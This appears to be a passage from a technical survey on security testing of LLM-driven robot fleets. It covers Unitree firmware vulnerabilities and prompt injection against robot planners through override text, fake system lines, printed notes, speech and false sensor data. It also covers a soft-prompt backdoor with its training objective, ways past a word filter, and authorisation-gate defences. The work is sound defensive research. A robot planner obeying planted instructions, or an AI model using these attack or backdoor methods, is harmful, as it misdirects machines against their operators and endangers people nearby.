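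The usual fix is to authenticate the sender on every interface, including internal ones, and to switch off interfaces that nobody needs. Hiding an interface is a weaker defense. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) reports that an attack on the Go2 by Laflamme and Ruikai Peng stopped working on firmware 1.1.11 because the robot no longer exposed the relevant topics. On the same day, they reached the vulnerable code through programs stored in the phone app instead.

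### Shared and embedded credentials

What an attacker learns from one robot should not help them attack another, but the UniPwn exploit worked on four Unitree models, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) describes three weaknesses in the Bluetooth service that connects the robots to Wi-Fi. The robots shared the same encryption keys, the login checked only for a fixed word, and the software inserted the user's text into system commands. An attacker could therefore log in to any of these robots within radio range and hide a command in the Wi-Fi settings. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-35027* adds that the command ran as root when the Wi-Fi service restarted.

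Makris and Finisterre, who discovered UniPwn, warned that an infected robot could search for nearby robots and infect them without human help, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The 2025 assessment of the G1 found another shared key, which protected configuration files on several units. A comparison table in that assessment lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which contradicts the assessment's account of both keys.

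The second UniBLEed attack, CVE-2026-76640, is harder to classify. A nearby device could ask the G1 for its key without pairing. The robot sent the key encrypted, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it, but the cloud did so for any logged-in account. With the key, Laflamme could make the robot join his own Wi-Fi network. He then gained root access through a buffer overflow, in which too much input overwrites neighbouring memory. In the matrix, the missing ownership check and the overflow both belong under missing authentication, the first in the cloud column and the second in the Bluetooth column. A note should link them, since neither cell alone shows how a stranger could take over the robot.

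Even giving each robot its own credential may not prevent an attacker who compromises one from controlling others. Each Shark robot vacuum had its own certificate, but Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that an attacker could use one vacuum's certificate to command others in the same cloud region, because the certificates' permissions were too broad.

The agent tests for this by taking a credential from Cart 1 and using it on Cart 2. The success check reads Cart 2's own state, for example whether it accepted a harmless change to its display name. A test bed with one robot cannot fill this cell, although the agent can still look for keys in the firmware. The usual fix is a separate key for each robot, stored in a chip that does not release it, along with a server that checks what each key may do. The manufacturer also needs a way to replace stolen keys.

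### Unprotected and replayable messages

An attacker may read, alter or resend a command in transit, even when it comes from an authorised sender. The G1's internal messages were unencrypted, so other machines on the local network could read them. Its media and chatbot connections were encrypted, but the software did not verify the server's certificate. An attacker who controlled the network could therefore pose as the server, and the robot would set up an encrypted connection with the attacker.

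A replay attack does not require the attacker to break any encryption. The attacker records a valid command and sends it again. In the warehouse, each mission token stays valid for ten minutes and covers many moves, so the command gate cannot reject a command merely because it has seen the token before. A recorded command to move forward would pass the signature, area and speed checks a second time. The usual fix is to number the commands and have the sender authenticate the number along with the rest. The gate then accepts command n only if

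n > n_last,

where n_last is the highest number it has accepted so far in that mission. A time limit on each command also helps, because an attacker might block a command and deliver it later for the first time.

A replay attack has worked if the target's planner log contains one command and its wheel sensors show two movements. For an altered message, the success check compares the speed the planner requested with the speed the cart reached.

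### What SROS2 protects

ROS 2 addresses many of these problems with SROS2, a set of tools that configures and enables the DDS security plugins. The robot's owner runs a certificate authority, which issues certificates to programs or groups of programs. When two programs connect, each verifies the other's certificate. A signed permissions file lists the topics on which each may publish or listen, and encryption protects the messages in transit. In the warehouse, the owner could give only the command gate permission to publish movement commands, so the motor controllers would ignore commands from the intruder on the wireless network.

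This protection is off by default. SROS2 also has a permissive mode, in which a program without security files starts unprotected instead of failing. One missing file on Cart 2 could therefore leave its motor controller unprotected while the other carts are secure. The agent should test each cart, not only the shared configuration.

Gelei Deng and colleagues, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), found four vulnerabilities in SROS2 itself. They built a formal model of the system and searched it with a model checker, a program that explores a model's possible states for violations of a rule. In simulations and on physical robots, they exploited the vulnerabilities to gain unauthorized permissions and read protected information. The study is four years old, so a tester should check whether these attacks work on the installed version.

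SROS2's design has other limits. An attacker who takes over the command gate's computer can use its certificate to send messages that SROS2 accepts as genuine. SROS2 checks who is sending and on which topic, but not whether the requested speed is safe. It also covers only DDS traffic, not Bluetooth, MQTT or updates. A bridge like the one on the G1 could defeat SROS2 if it held a valid certificate and accepted messages from anyone, because it would pass a stranger's commands into the protected network as its own.

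### Unsigned updates

A robot should install only software that its manufacturer has approved. Encrypting updates does not ensure this if attackers can get the key. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), by Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), describes this weakness in Unitree's update files. Anyone who recovers the key can alter the firmware, and a robot will accept the altered version. The group rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10, assuming that the attacker has local access and that a user takes some action. A digital signature avoids the problem because the robot holds only the key for checking signatures, which cannot produce new ones.

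Signed software can still be dangerous if it is old. In a downgrade attack, the attacker installs a genuine earlier version with a known weakness. Laflamme and Peng used a community recovery tool to load version 1.1.7 onto their Go2, which let them log in through UniPwn. They did this to their own robot for research, but an intruder could do the same. A robot can prevent this by storing a minimum version number and rejecting anything lower.

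Everything else a robot runs needs integrity protection too. The Go2's phone app stores programs that users build from ready-made blocks, and NVD's *CVE-2026-27510* reports that these programs had no such protection. Someone who altered the app's database could get code onto the robot without using the official update channel.

The agent tests updates by changing a harmless detail in a genuine update file, such as the version label. The test succeeds only if the change appears after a restart, because a robot may download a modified file and still refuse to install it. An interrupted update can make a board unusable, so this test should run on a hardware-in-the-loop setup with a spare board available. The usual fix includes checking the software's signature during installation and each time the robot starts.

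### Exposed data

Robots record audio and video and store maps, and only authorised people should have access to this data. On the G1, audio, video and laser scans passed unencrypted over the local network, where an intruder could copy them.

What the robot sent to its manufacturer is less certain. The researchers recorded its outgoing data for ten minutes in September 2025, capturing it just before encryption. Every 300 seconds, the robot sent reports of about 4.5 kilobytes containing battery levels, joint temperatures, its orientation and a list of running services. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* says the transmissions also included audio and video. In the shorter paper with Makris and Finisterre, the researchers acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm this.

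The traffic figures are also inconclusive. The captured reports amount to roughly 120 bits per second, but the paper gives the traffic to the main server as about 1.03 million bits per second. Either something else accounted for nearly all of that traffic or one of the measurements was wrong. The test is good evidence that the G1 sends status data regularly, and the rest of the reported traffic is worth examining more closely.

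The owner can use encryption and access rules to keep strangers from viewing the robot's camera. For a tester, the manufacturer's collection of status reports is a separate problem. It depends on what the owner agreed to, and the owner may need an option to switch the reports off. In both cases, the tester can plant a record, such as an invented room name on the robot's map, and the success check can look for it on the attacker's machine or in the outgoing data before encryption.

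### Loss of the stop function or of availability

A robot's operators must be able to stop it at any time, and it should otherwise be available for work. Modern Robotics summarises three flaws that INCIBE disclosed in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another let a modified app join the operator's session unnoticed. The third let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and prevent them from regaining control.

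An attacker who triggers the stop halts the robot's work, but cutting off the operator can be worse because the robot may keep moving. Attackers can also flood the network with messages, jam the radio or crash the controller. The warehouse's red stop buttons have their own wiring, so none of these attacks should disable them. A stop button in a phone app would be much easier to block.

During such an attack, the success check measures the time from the button press until the cart stands still, using a sensor that does not depend on the network under attack. The attack succeeds if this time exceeds the owner's limit. The agent should also try the attack while the cart carries a load, since the network may be only part of the reason for a late stop.

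A common fix is a watchdog, a timer in the motor controller that halts the cart when no valid command has arrived for, say, half a second. This protects people but makes the fleet easier to stop, because an attacker only has to jam the radio. Most owners will accept that trade-off in a warehouse, but an owner whose robot carries medicine through a hospital may also need a second communication link.

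### Which Unitree weaknesses have fixes

| Weakness | Affected products | Fix status |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn: CVE-2025-35027 and three related numbers | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | Unitree said in September 2025 that it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update |
| Go2 middleware: CVE-2026-27509 | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 on the EDU version | Patch in 1.1.13, but probably none for EDU |
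| Go2 user programs: CVE-2026-27510 | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 | Patch in 1.1.13, February 2026 |
| Update files: CVE-2026-1442 | All current Unitree products on 26 February 2026 | No confirmed fix |
| UniBLEed over the network: CVE-2026-76639 | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack |
| UniBLEed over Bluetooth: CVE-2026-76640 | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Ownership check in the cloud since July 2026; 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack |

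Much of the last column relies on the manufacturer's statements. The UniPwn entry comes from Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw* (2025), which reports only the company's statement. Laflamme did not retest a fix that Unitree announced for the Go2 in December 2025, and Modern Robotics says he has not checked firmware 1.5.5.0 either. The affected versions are also slightly uncertain. INCIBE includes all G1 EDU firmware up to 1.5.2, while Хакер gives a range from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 on one hardware revision and reports successful attacks on four robots.

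The change in Unitree's cloud protected every G1 at once, without any action by the owners. It also broke Laflamme's method of spreading the attack from one robot to another, which he had tried only on two robots in one room. But it did not repair the firmware, and Хакер notes that an attacker who already has a robot's key can still use that key. Laflamme expects the middleware flaw to remain in the Go2 EDU because of what that version is for. Its owners can keep the robot on a separate network, where fewer people can reach it.

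Many known robot flaws have no confirmed fix. Modern Robotics describes a public database of robot weaknesses in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific entries (about 50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the entries for AI software. Universal Robots did name the version that fixes its flaw, PolyScope 5.25.1, so owners know what to install and testers know what to retest.

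## Attack classes in the language model and the fleet

The flaws in the Unitree robots are ordinary software bugs, which a manufacturer can usually fix by changing the code. A robot planner has a different kind of weakness because, like the testing agent, it can treat outside text as its user's instructions. An attacker who can add text to its input may therefore be able to redirect the robot without stealing a password or forging a message.

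These attacks get their own rows in the coverage matrix, which also needs columns for the operator's text or speech, the camera, the microphone, the range sensors, the planner's tuning data and messages from other robots.

### Direct manipulation of instructions

In direct manipulation, the attacker instructs the robot as a user would and tries to get it to make a movement that the planner should refuse. Chatbot researchers call this jailbreaking. Huang and colleagues point out that on a robot, the planner must produce commands that the robot's software accepts, not just forbidden text. Many chatbot jailbreaks fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist.

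BadRobot, an attack study that Huang and colleagues review, exploits planners that refuse a request in words but still output the commands for it. A success check that reads only the planner's reply would count this as a failed attack, so the check should read the command log or the wheel sensors.

A malicious instruction must pass through the planner and then the command gate to reach the motors. The planner's training stops only some of these instructions, so the command gate should stop the rest.

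Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, measured how often planners follow attack text. A simulated TurtleBot3 running ROS 2 had the task of driving to zone A, and the attack text was meant to send it to zone B. One version told the planner to ignore its earlier instructions. Another put the new destination on a separate line that looked like a system message, and another imitated the markers that some models use to set off an instruction. Dorzhiev ran each version 100 times on five models.

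| Robot planner | Plain override | Fake system line | Fake instruction markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n, about 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A testing agent that tried only the plain override would have reported two of these planners as secure. Dorzhiev suspects that their training targeted words such as "ignore", which the other versions don't need. The largest Llama model did worse than the smaller one, so size alone does not protect a planner. However, the experiment included too few models to separate the effects of size and training. The 61% is partly an artefact, because 15% of those runs timed out and counted as failures.

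The rates probably overstate the danger to a robot with a separate operator. Here, the same text contained both the attack and the legitimate task, so the planner had no trusted instruction to compare the attack with. No gate had access to the intended destination either. Ordinary code turned the planner's choice of zone into a velocity, and driving to zone B was normal behaviour for the robot.

Dorzhiev then added a filter in front of the planner. It searches for suspicious words and formats, blocks any message that names both zones, and sends other doubtful messages to a second language model. The filter stopped the known attacks, but 58 of 570 attempts with 19 disguised versions got through. All 58 came from two versions, one with a synonym missing from the word list and one that spelled out the command with hyphens. They never reached the second language model because the word search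 had passed them as clean.

The filter raised no false alarms on 20 legitimate commands, but each named only one zone. An order to take a box from shelf 14 to the packing table names two places, so a similar rule in the warehouse might block everyday work.

### Instructions planted in the surroundings

An attacker who cannot speak to the robot can leave a note where its camera will see it. This is indirect prompt injection again, but here the planted text makes the robot move. The camera captures the text, the planner writes it into the plan, and the gate then receives a command that looks ordinary.

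Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. A planner received the photograph with a command to put a fruit in the blue basket, and had to name an object, a basket and the steps in between. They combined 20 attack notes and one harmless note with three arrangements of the table, three wordings of the command and three models, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials.

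The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Neither the harmless note nor notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels ever caused the attacker's outcome. The most successful notes imitated messages from the system, an operator or a safety officer, and redirected GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command.

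More detailed commands did not prevent the attack. Notes that proposed a new sorting rule failed in every trial in which the operator only named the basket. These notes succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini when the operator's command spelled out a sorting rule, perhaps because the command then contained a rule that the note could replace.

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the planner's short explanation referred to the note, so a tester can search the log for such references. The references also show that the planners had read the notes and given them priority over the operator, so a sharper camera would not prevent these attacks.

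Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to inattention and state that the model obeyed the note whenever it mentioned it. But their own figures show that Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in about 345 trials, or 20.2% of the 1,710 failed attacks on it, and obeyed in only 90. Its resistance may therefore be less fragile than they suggest.

They also tried three defences:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
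|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second query that compares the plan with the command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Software that covers all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text works best, but a warehouse robot has to read shelf numbers and box labels. The other two defences leave the decision to a language model. A command gate could do better by comparing the chosen basket with the one the operator named, without having to judge the note.

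The study shows that a note can produce a wrong plan, but no robot carried out these plans, so a tester would still have to confirm that the robot moves wrongly. A moving robot would also see the note from changing distances and angles. None of the three models is among the strongest today, so a tester should measure the rate again on the target system's planner.

The same attack can also be delivered by speech. Dorzhiev turned the three attack texts into synthetic speech, transcribed each one with the speech recogniser Whisper, and gave each transcript to DeepSeek-V4-Flash 30 times. Two attacks succeeded every time. Whisper garbled the fake instruction markers in the third, with a word error rate of 91.7%, but that attack still worked in 29 of 30 runs (97%), compared with 61% as typed text, so poor transcription does not protect against these attacks. The test used audio files rather than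 a microphone, so it can't show how close an attacker would have to be to a robot in a noisy building.

### False sensor readings

Some planners receive their range measurements as text. In Dorzhiev's simulated robot, a program divided the laser scan into eight directions, described each as clear or close, and put the descriptions in the planner's system prompt, which normally holds the developer's instructions. The attacker published false scans on the laser scanner's topic. The path from there to the motors ran through that program and the planner. The filter missed the attack because it inspected only user messages.

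DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted on the false scans in all 90 runs. A false obstacle in front made the robot turn, and false obstacles on all sides made it stop. The robot also stopped when false obstacles blocked seven directions but left the way ahead clear.

These results provide little evidence about the attack's difficulty. An attacker who can publish laser scans on an unprotected ROS 2 network can usually publish velocity commands too, as Dorzhiev acknowledges, but false scans are harder to notice. The planner issues the commands itself, so a gate that checks where commands come from will accept them, and the log shows a robot reacting sensibly to an obstacle. Dorzhiev also ran the test without live scans from the simulator, so the false readings did not compete with genuine ones.

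SROS2 should have stopped this attack by rejecting messages from an unauthorised program. If the attacker already controls a program with permission to publish scans, the robot needs a second source, such as a camera or a bumper, to compare with the laser. The tester also needs a second source to check whether the attack succeeded, because the attacker has falsified the laser topic.

### Backdoored planners

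An attacker can also compromise the planner before the robot is switched on. In a backdoor attack, someone alters the model's training so that the model behaves normally until a certain word appears in the instruction. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built such an attack for robots whose language model stays unchanged on a central server. The developer adapts the model to a particular job with a soft prompt, a short block of numbers that the software places before each instruction. The attacker plants the backdoor by supplying the examples used to tune these numbers, or by doing the tuning.

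The tuning searches for a soft prompt P that makes the following sum as small as possible, averaged over the training examples:

L(F(P ⊕ x), y) + L(F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ), y_bad).

Here F is the unchanged language model, x is the instruction, τ is the trigger word, and ⊕ joins inputs. L measures how far the model's output is from the target plan. The first term rewards the correct plan y for an ordinary instruction, and the second rewards the attacker's plan y_bad when the trigger is present. Once the robot is in use, the attacker still has to get the trigger word into an instruction.

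The researchers tested seven open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, each with two triggers. When a trigger was present, the output contained on average between 97.3% and 100% of the attacker's steps. This measure gives partial credit, for example to a plan that fetched a knife without using it, but that hardly matters at such high values. Without a trigger, the harmful steps almost never appeared.

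Ordinary acceptance tests would probably miss this backdoor. Al Nahian and colleagues ran untriggered plans for six household tasks in a simulator, and each of the five models they compared had a slightly higher average success rate with the backdoor than without it.

A testing agent could instead add unfamiliar words to harmless instructions and look for sudden changes in the plan. In one model with ten triggers taken from earlier research or chosen at random, words that were not triggers set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time. With optimised triggers, this fell to 2.5%. If each new word had an independent 2.5% chance of setting off the attack, testing 120 words would have about a 95% chance of exposing the backdoor. A backdoor with fewer triggers might be harder to find.

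A signature on the soft prompt would stop an outsider from replacing it, but would not help if the manufacturer had tuned it on poisoned examples before signing it. In that case, a check on the finished plan has to stop the attack. The researchers also had a physical arm carry out one triggered plan, with a toy knife and a toy hand. This shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but the success rates were measured on generated text.

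In *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), several members of the team propose a defence in which a separate, trusted language model judges each plan before the robot acts. The software removes objects that the plan does not use, then shows the judge one action at a time and keeps a record of how each action changes the room. This should help with harm that builds up over several steps, as when a robot pours detergent into a glass and later empties the glass into a coffee machine.

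To test the method, the researchers inserted harmful behaviour into ordinary household plans and compared six judges. When the judges read each whole plan at once, at least 90% of their alarms were correct, but the share of harmful plans they caught ranged from 51% to 96%. Judging step by step helped the three weakest judges catch more harmful plans, but mainly added false alarms for the other three. Grok-3-mini's share of correct alarms fell from 93% to 69%, partly because it flagged harmless actions such as walking up to a bin.

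Altaweel and colleagues did not test the defence on a backdoored planner, so these figures do not measure how many MuTRAP plans it would stop. They found that judges most often missed plans that disposed of keys, wallets or phones. Throwing something away is usually harmless in itself and wrong only when the owner wants to keep it, so a judge that looks for danger will tend to overlook such plans.

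### Safe movements that nobody authorised

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, treat this problem as a separate attack class, which they call safety-compliant mission hijacking. In their example, a hospital robot has an order to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera captures a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The planner changes the destination, and the robot drives there slowly, touches no one, and delivers the medicine to the wrong place.

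For a plan P, a signed mission M and a starting state s₀, they define a successful attack as

SCMH(P, M, s₀) = X(P, s₀) · SA(P) · (1 − AA(P, M)) = 1.

Each factor is either 0 or 1. X is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, SA is 1 if the safety check accepts every action, and AA is 1 if the mission authorises every action. So the attack succeeds if the plan is feasible and passes the safety check but contains at least one unauthorised action.

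A better collision or speed check would not solve the problem, because such a check, S(s, a), depends only on the robot's state s and the proposed action a. It does not take the mission as an input, so if driving to Station 103 is safe, the check approves it even when the operator chose a different station.

An attacker can change more than the robot's destination. The robot might pick up a different object, enter a room outside the permitted area or switch on a camera it does not need. It might also exceed the speed limit the operator set for the mission while staying below its general speed limit.

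#### The two gates

AuthGuard-R places an authorisation gate beside the safety gate, and an action reaches the motors only if both accept it:

Exec(s, a, t) = G_A(s, a, t) ∧ G_S(s, a),

where G_A is the authorisation gate, G_S the safety gate and t the time. The operator confirms and signs a token before the mission begins. Like the warehouse's mission token, it limits the robot, the area and the time, but it also lists the permitted actions and objects, numerical limits and any further approvals.

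Software converts each proposal into a record with fixed fields, such as the object and the destination. Like the warehouse's gate, the authorisation gate checks the token's signature, robot and expiry time. It also looks up whether the mission is still active, then checks the action against the permitted set and requests any missing approvals.

Each field also has a label for its origin. The planner may use text from the camera as evidence that a station is closed, but only a newly signed mission can change the destination. Even if the notice in the hospital is genuine, the robot has to send a request to the operator, who signs a new token. This is slower than trusting the notice, but the planner cannot verify that the notice is genuine.

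The warehouse's simpler gate does not check which box a cart carries or which table inside the permitted area it drives to.

#### Results on attacks and legitimate tasks

Chepuri and Srivastava tested two planners with six kinds of attack. They ran each kind ten times with prepared texts and ten times with a second language model that revised its text in response to the planner's reply.

| Robot planner | Attack text | Unauthorised actions | Blocked |
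|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prepared | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised by a model | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prepared | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised by a model | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The planners differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks, and the same planner could resist one attack well and another poorly. With the prepared texts, Haiku never changed the destination but chose the wrong object in all ten trials. The gate blocked all 109 unauthorised actions. In the other 131 trials the planner produced none, so Chepuri and Srivastava rightly do not credit the gate for those.

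The perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because a trial counted as a violation if the planner changed a protected field of the mission, and the gate compares those same fields with the token. The result is good evidence that the software does what its designers intended, but it does not show whether real missions list everything that matters. In an early run, the gate let a robot return to its base when its battery was not low, because the mission did not include the battery condition. The gate rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition.

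The researchers also wrote attacks by hand, including some on the tokens and approvals. The text mentions eleven of these attacks, but the results by category add up to ten. The safety gate alone accepted all of them, and the two gates together accepted none. The researchers chose attacks that the safety gate would accept, so this comparison shows that the gap exists but not how common it is.

The two gates accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test, but seven is too few to judge how much they would disrupt ordinary work. By the same calculation as for the 40 failed Bluetooth attempts, the gates could wrongly refuse up to about 35% of legitimate actions and still plausibly accept all seven. An owner would also want to know how often staff have to sign a new mission because a room really is closed.

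The prototype handles actions as data records, without a simulator or a robot. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that it rejects unauthorised actions if nobody can forge a signature, the checking code is correct and the records accurately describe the real actions. The last assumption is the hardest to meet on a robot. If the positioning software confuses two rooms, the gate can approve the right destination while the robot enters the wrong room.

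Neither gate ensures that the robot finishes its task. An attacker who keeps showing a robot false warnings may make it wait or stop, and stopping is usually safe and permitted. The tester should therefore record whether the robot finished the task as well as whether the gates blocked the attack.

### Attacks that need several robots

**Reuse of authority** means using a token issued for one robot to command another, which should reject it. This can happen even when each robot has its own keys, so it differs from a credential shared by the fleet. AuthGuard-R includes the robot's identity in the signed data, and the robot compares it with an identity stored locally, since an attacker could alter a name sent over the network. In the warehouse, the testing agent sends Cart 1 a movement command with Cart 2's token. It should also try the token on the arm, because a permission that is harmless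 for a cart may be dangerous for a stronger machine.

**Replay of a mission.** Numbered commands stop an attacker from repeating a single movement, but the attacker may still resubmit a whole mission after it ends. The gate therefore needs a lasting record of completed and cancelled missions. If someone restores the controller from a backup, that record may revert too, and an old token becomes valid again until it expires. Testers can cause this when they reset the test bed between runs. They should issue new tokens after each reset and test the restored backup as a separate case.

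**False messages between robots.** Suppose an intruder controls Cart 1 and falsely reports that an aisle is blocked. The planner sends Carts 2 and 3 on a longer route inside their permitted areas. SROS2 accepts the report because Cart 1 has a valid certificate, and both of AuthGuard-R's gates could accept the new route. The list of origins in Chepuri and Srivastava has no label for other robots, so a developer would have to add one. The planner could then seek confirmation from a second cart or a fixed camera before redirecting the fleet. The success check compares the report with the aisle's actual state, which the tester knows.

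**Evasion of joint approval.** Some actions, such as entering a restricted room, should need more than one person's consent. An attacker can try to get around this by reusing an old approval or describing a risky action as a routine one. AuthGuard-R gives each action a risk score ρ and requires one approval if ρ < τ₁, two if τ₁ ≤ ρ < τ₂, and a larger fixed number if ρ ≥ τ₂. It counters both attacks by tying each approval to an exact action and using ordinary code to assign the risk score.

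Dividing the risk among robots is harder to prevent. Parking one cart beside a fire exit may be low-risk, but three carts side by side could block the exit. Scoring each action separately would not detect this, so the gate would also need a rule about the fleet's combined position. The agent can test for this weakness in simulation by requesting each of the three moves under a separate mission.

**An attack can spread from one robot to the next.** Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on the G1 exploited ordinary software. Attacks can also spread through a language model, since text that Cart 1 reads may end up in notes or messages that influence Cart 2. Dorzhiev cites work in which one compromised robot passed unsafe behaviour to others in a fleet. In the warehouse, an attack may not have to spread, because the same planner directs all four machines.

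Chepuri and Srivastava suggest tracing a unique marker from an untrusted source through the system. A tester can adapt this by putting a harmless invented word on a box in front of Cart 1 and searching for it in the planner's input for Cart 2. If the word appears there, text can pass from one robot to the other. The tester must then check whether such text can also change a movement.

### Hardware, simulation and argument

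The table lists the strongest evidence in the studies discussed here for each attack class. Other work may have gone further, especially on fleets.

| Attack class | Evidence | Still to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manipulation | Real robots, in the RoboPAIR and BadRobot studies that Samarakoon and colleagues and Chepuri and Srivastava cite; larger samples in simulation | Rates on current planners behind a command gate |
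| Printed instructions | Plans from photographs of a real workspace | The resulting movement |
| Spoken instructions | Simulation with synthetic speech | Range and background noise |
| False laser scans | Simulation | Competition with genuine scans |
| Backdoored planner | One demonstration on a real arm; rates from generated plans | How often the physical attack works |
| Safe but unauthorised actions | Software prototype without a simulator | Movement, and the effect on everyday work |
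| Reuse of authority, mission replay, evasion of joint approval | One hand-written case each in the same prototype, all blocked by the gate | Attacks on a working fleet |
| False messages between robots | Argument, supported by the false laser scans in simulation | The attack itself |
| Dividing a risky action among robots | Argument only | The attack itself |
| Spread between robots | Two real robots over Bluetooth; one cited study for language models | Spread through planted text on real robots |

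The prototype's three cases are stronger evidence for the defence than for the attack. They show that a gate with the right checks refuses a borrowed token, an ended mission or a missing approval, but they do not show how many existing fleets lack those checks. A testing agent can find the missing checks fairly easily in containers, because the controller's decision to accept or refuse a token does not depend on friction, radio range or the weight of the cart.

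## How a testing agent works through a robot system

To find out whether a controller checks its tokens, or to fill any other cell of the coverage matrix, a testing agent repeats a short loop. In the warehouse's test bed, one round might go like this:

1. The agent maps the system. It scans the wireless network, finds the shared controller, the carts and the arm, and notices that Cart 2's motor controller listens for movement messages.
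2. It forms a hypothesis, for example that this motor controller obeys any program on the network, with or without a token.
3. It chooses a tool. A scanner cannot test the hypothesis, so the agent picks a small program that sends a single ROS 2 message.
4. It acts. After a person has approved the movement, the agent tells Cart 2 to drive forward at 0.1 metres per second for one second.
5. It reads the result. The tool reports that it sent the message, but the wheel sensors show no movement.
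6. It updates its memory with the exact message, the state of the cart and the outcome.
7. It plans the next round.

Cart 2 may have refused the message because it had no token, or ignored it because the agent got the data format wrong. To find out which, the agent can record a genuine command and compare it with its own. If it instead notes that Cart 2 is secure, the mistake goes into its memory, and the agent has no reason to try that interface again.

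The agent needs this memory because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a few scans can produce more than that. Many agents therefore pass a summary from one round to the next. Somma and colleagues object that summaries lose details. If a summary omits a failed attempt, the agent may repeat it, and if it omits a password found on Cart 1, the agent cannot try that password on Cart 3.

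### Three agents and a shared memory

Somma and colleagues divide the loop among three agents. The Planner, which is part of the testing system and not the robot, decides what to do next. An executor carries out the tasks, and a memory agent records what happened.

A person starts the test by entering a range of network addresses. The planning agent writes a list of tasks, each with a target, a type and any earlier tasks it depends on. Ordinary code checks the list's format before the executor turns each task into a command and runs it. The memory agent then stores the outcome and gives the planning agent whatever is relevant to the next round.

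The store, GraphMemory, is a map of the network in which each machine is a node. When a scan finds a new machine, the memory agent adds a node. When a later task concerns a known machine, the agent adds the result and the task number to the existing node. If the agents scanned Cart 2 in the morning and read one of its topics in the afternoon, both results would appear under Cart 2. The owner can trace which agent ran which command and when. Somma and colleagues expect this to help with the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

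The trace's accuracy depends on the memory agent, which ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. If it misreads a scan, the planning agent receives the error as fact. A tester should therefore also keep the raw output.

The test bed imitates a factory in Docker containers. Two containers simulate robots, one running ROS 1 and the other ROS 2, and a third passes messages between them. Another runs a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that switches machinery on and off. The last simulates a Universal Robots arm, which repeats a movement as long as the PLC sends it data.

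The agents had four tasks: find all six nodes on the network, find the ROS 1 master (the program that helps ROS 1 nodes locate one another), list the active topics, and read a message from one of them. Somma and colleagues count the last two as exploitation, although ROS 1 has no built-in authentication, so any program that finds the master can list the topics and subscribe to them. The last three tasks concerned only the ROS 1 robot, and none of the four required the agents to send a movement command.

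### How much the fixed routines contributed

Somma and colleagues tried four language models in the planning role, running each five times, and kept the small Llama model in the other two roles. They then repeated the tests with HackSynth, an earlier system with one agent for planning and one for summarising.

| System | Planning model | Find all nodes | Find ROS 1 master | List topics | Read message |
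|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joanneum | Llama 3.3 70B | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Joanneum | DeepSeek V3.2 | 5/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 |
| Joanneum | Gemma 3 27B | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Joanneum | Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| HackSynth | Llama 3.3 70B | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| HackSynth | DeepSeek V3.2 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| HackSynth | Gemma 3 27B | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| HackSynth | Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 4/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

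The 100% success rate in the paper's abstract applies only to Llama 3.3 70B and is based on only five runs. Across all four planning models, the Joanneum system completed the last task in 5 of 20 runs (25%). The paper's text also states that DeepSeek solved the last two tasks, which contradicts the table. The table is probably right, because the text also describes how DeepSeek overlooked the ROS master even though it was in the scan results.

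The new system was no better than HackSynth at finding the ROS master. Across the four models, it succeeded in 6 of 20 runs and HackSynth in 7. The systems differed mainly on the last two tasks, where HackSynth never succeeded.

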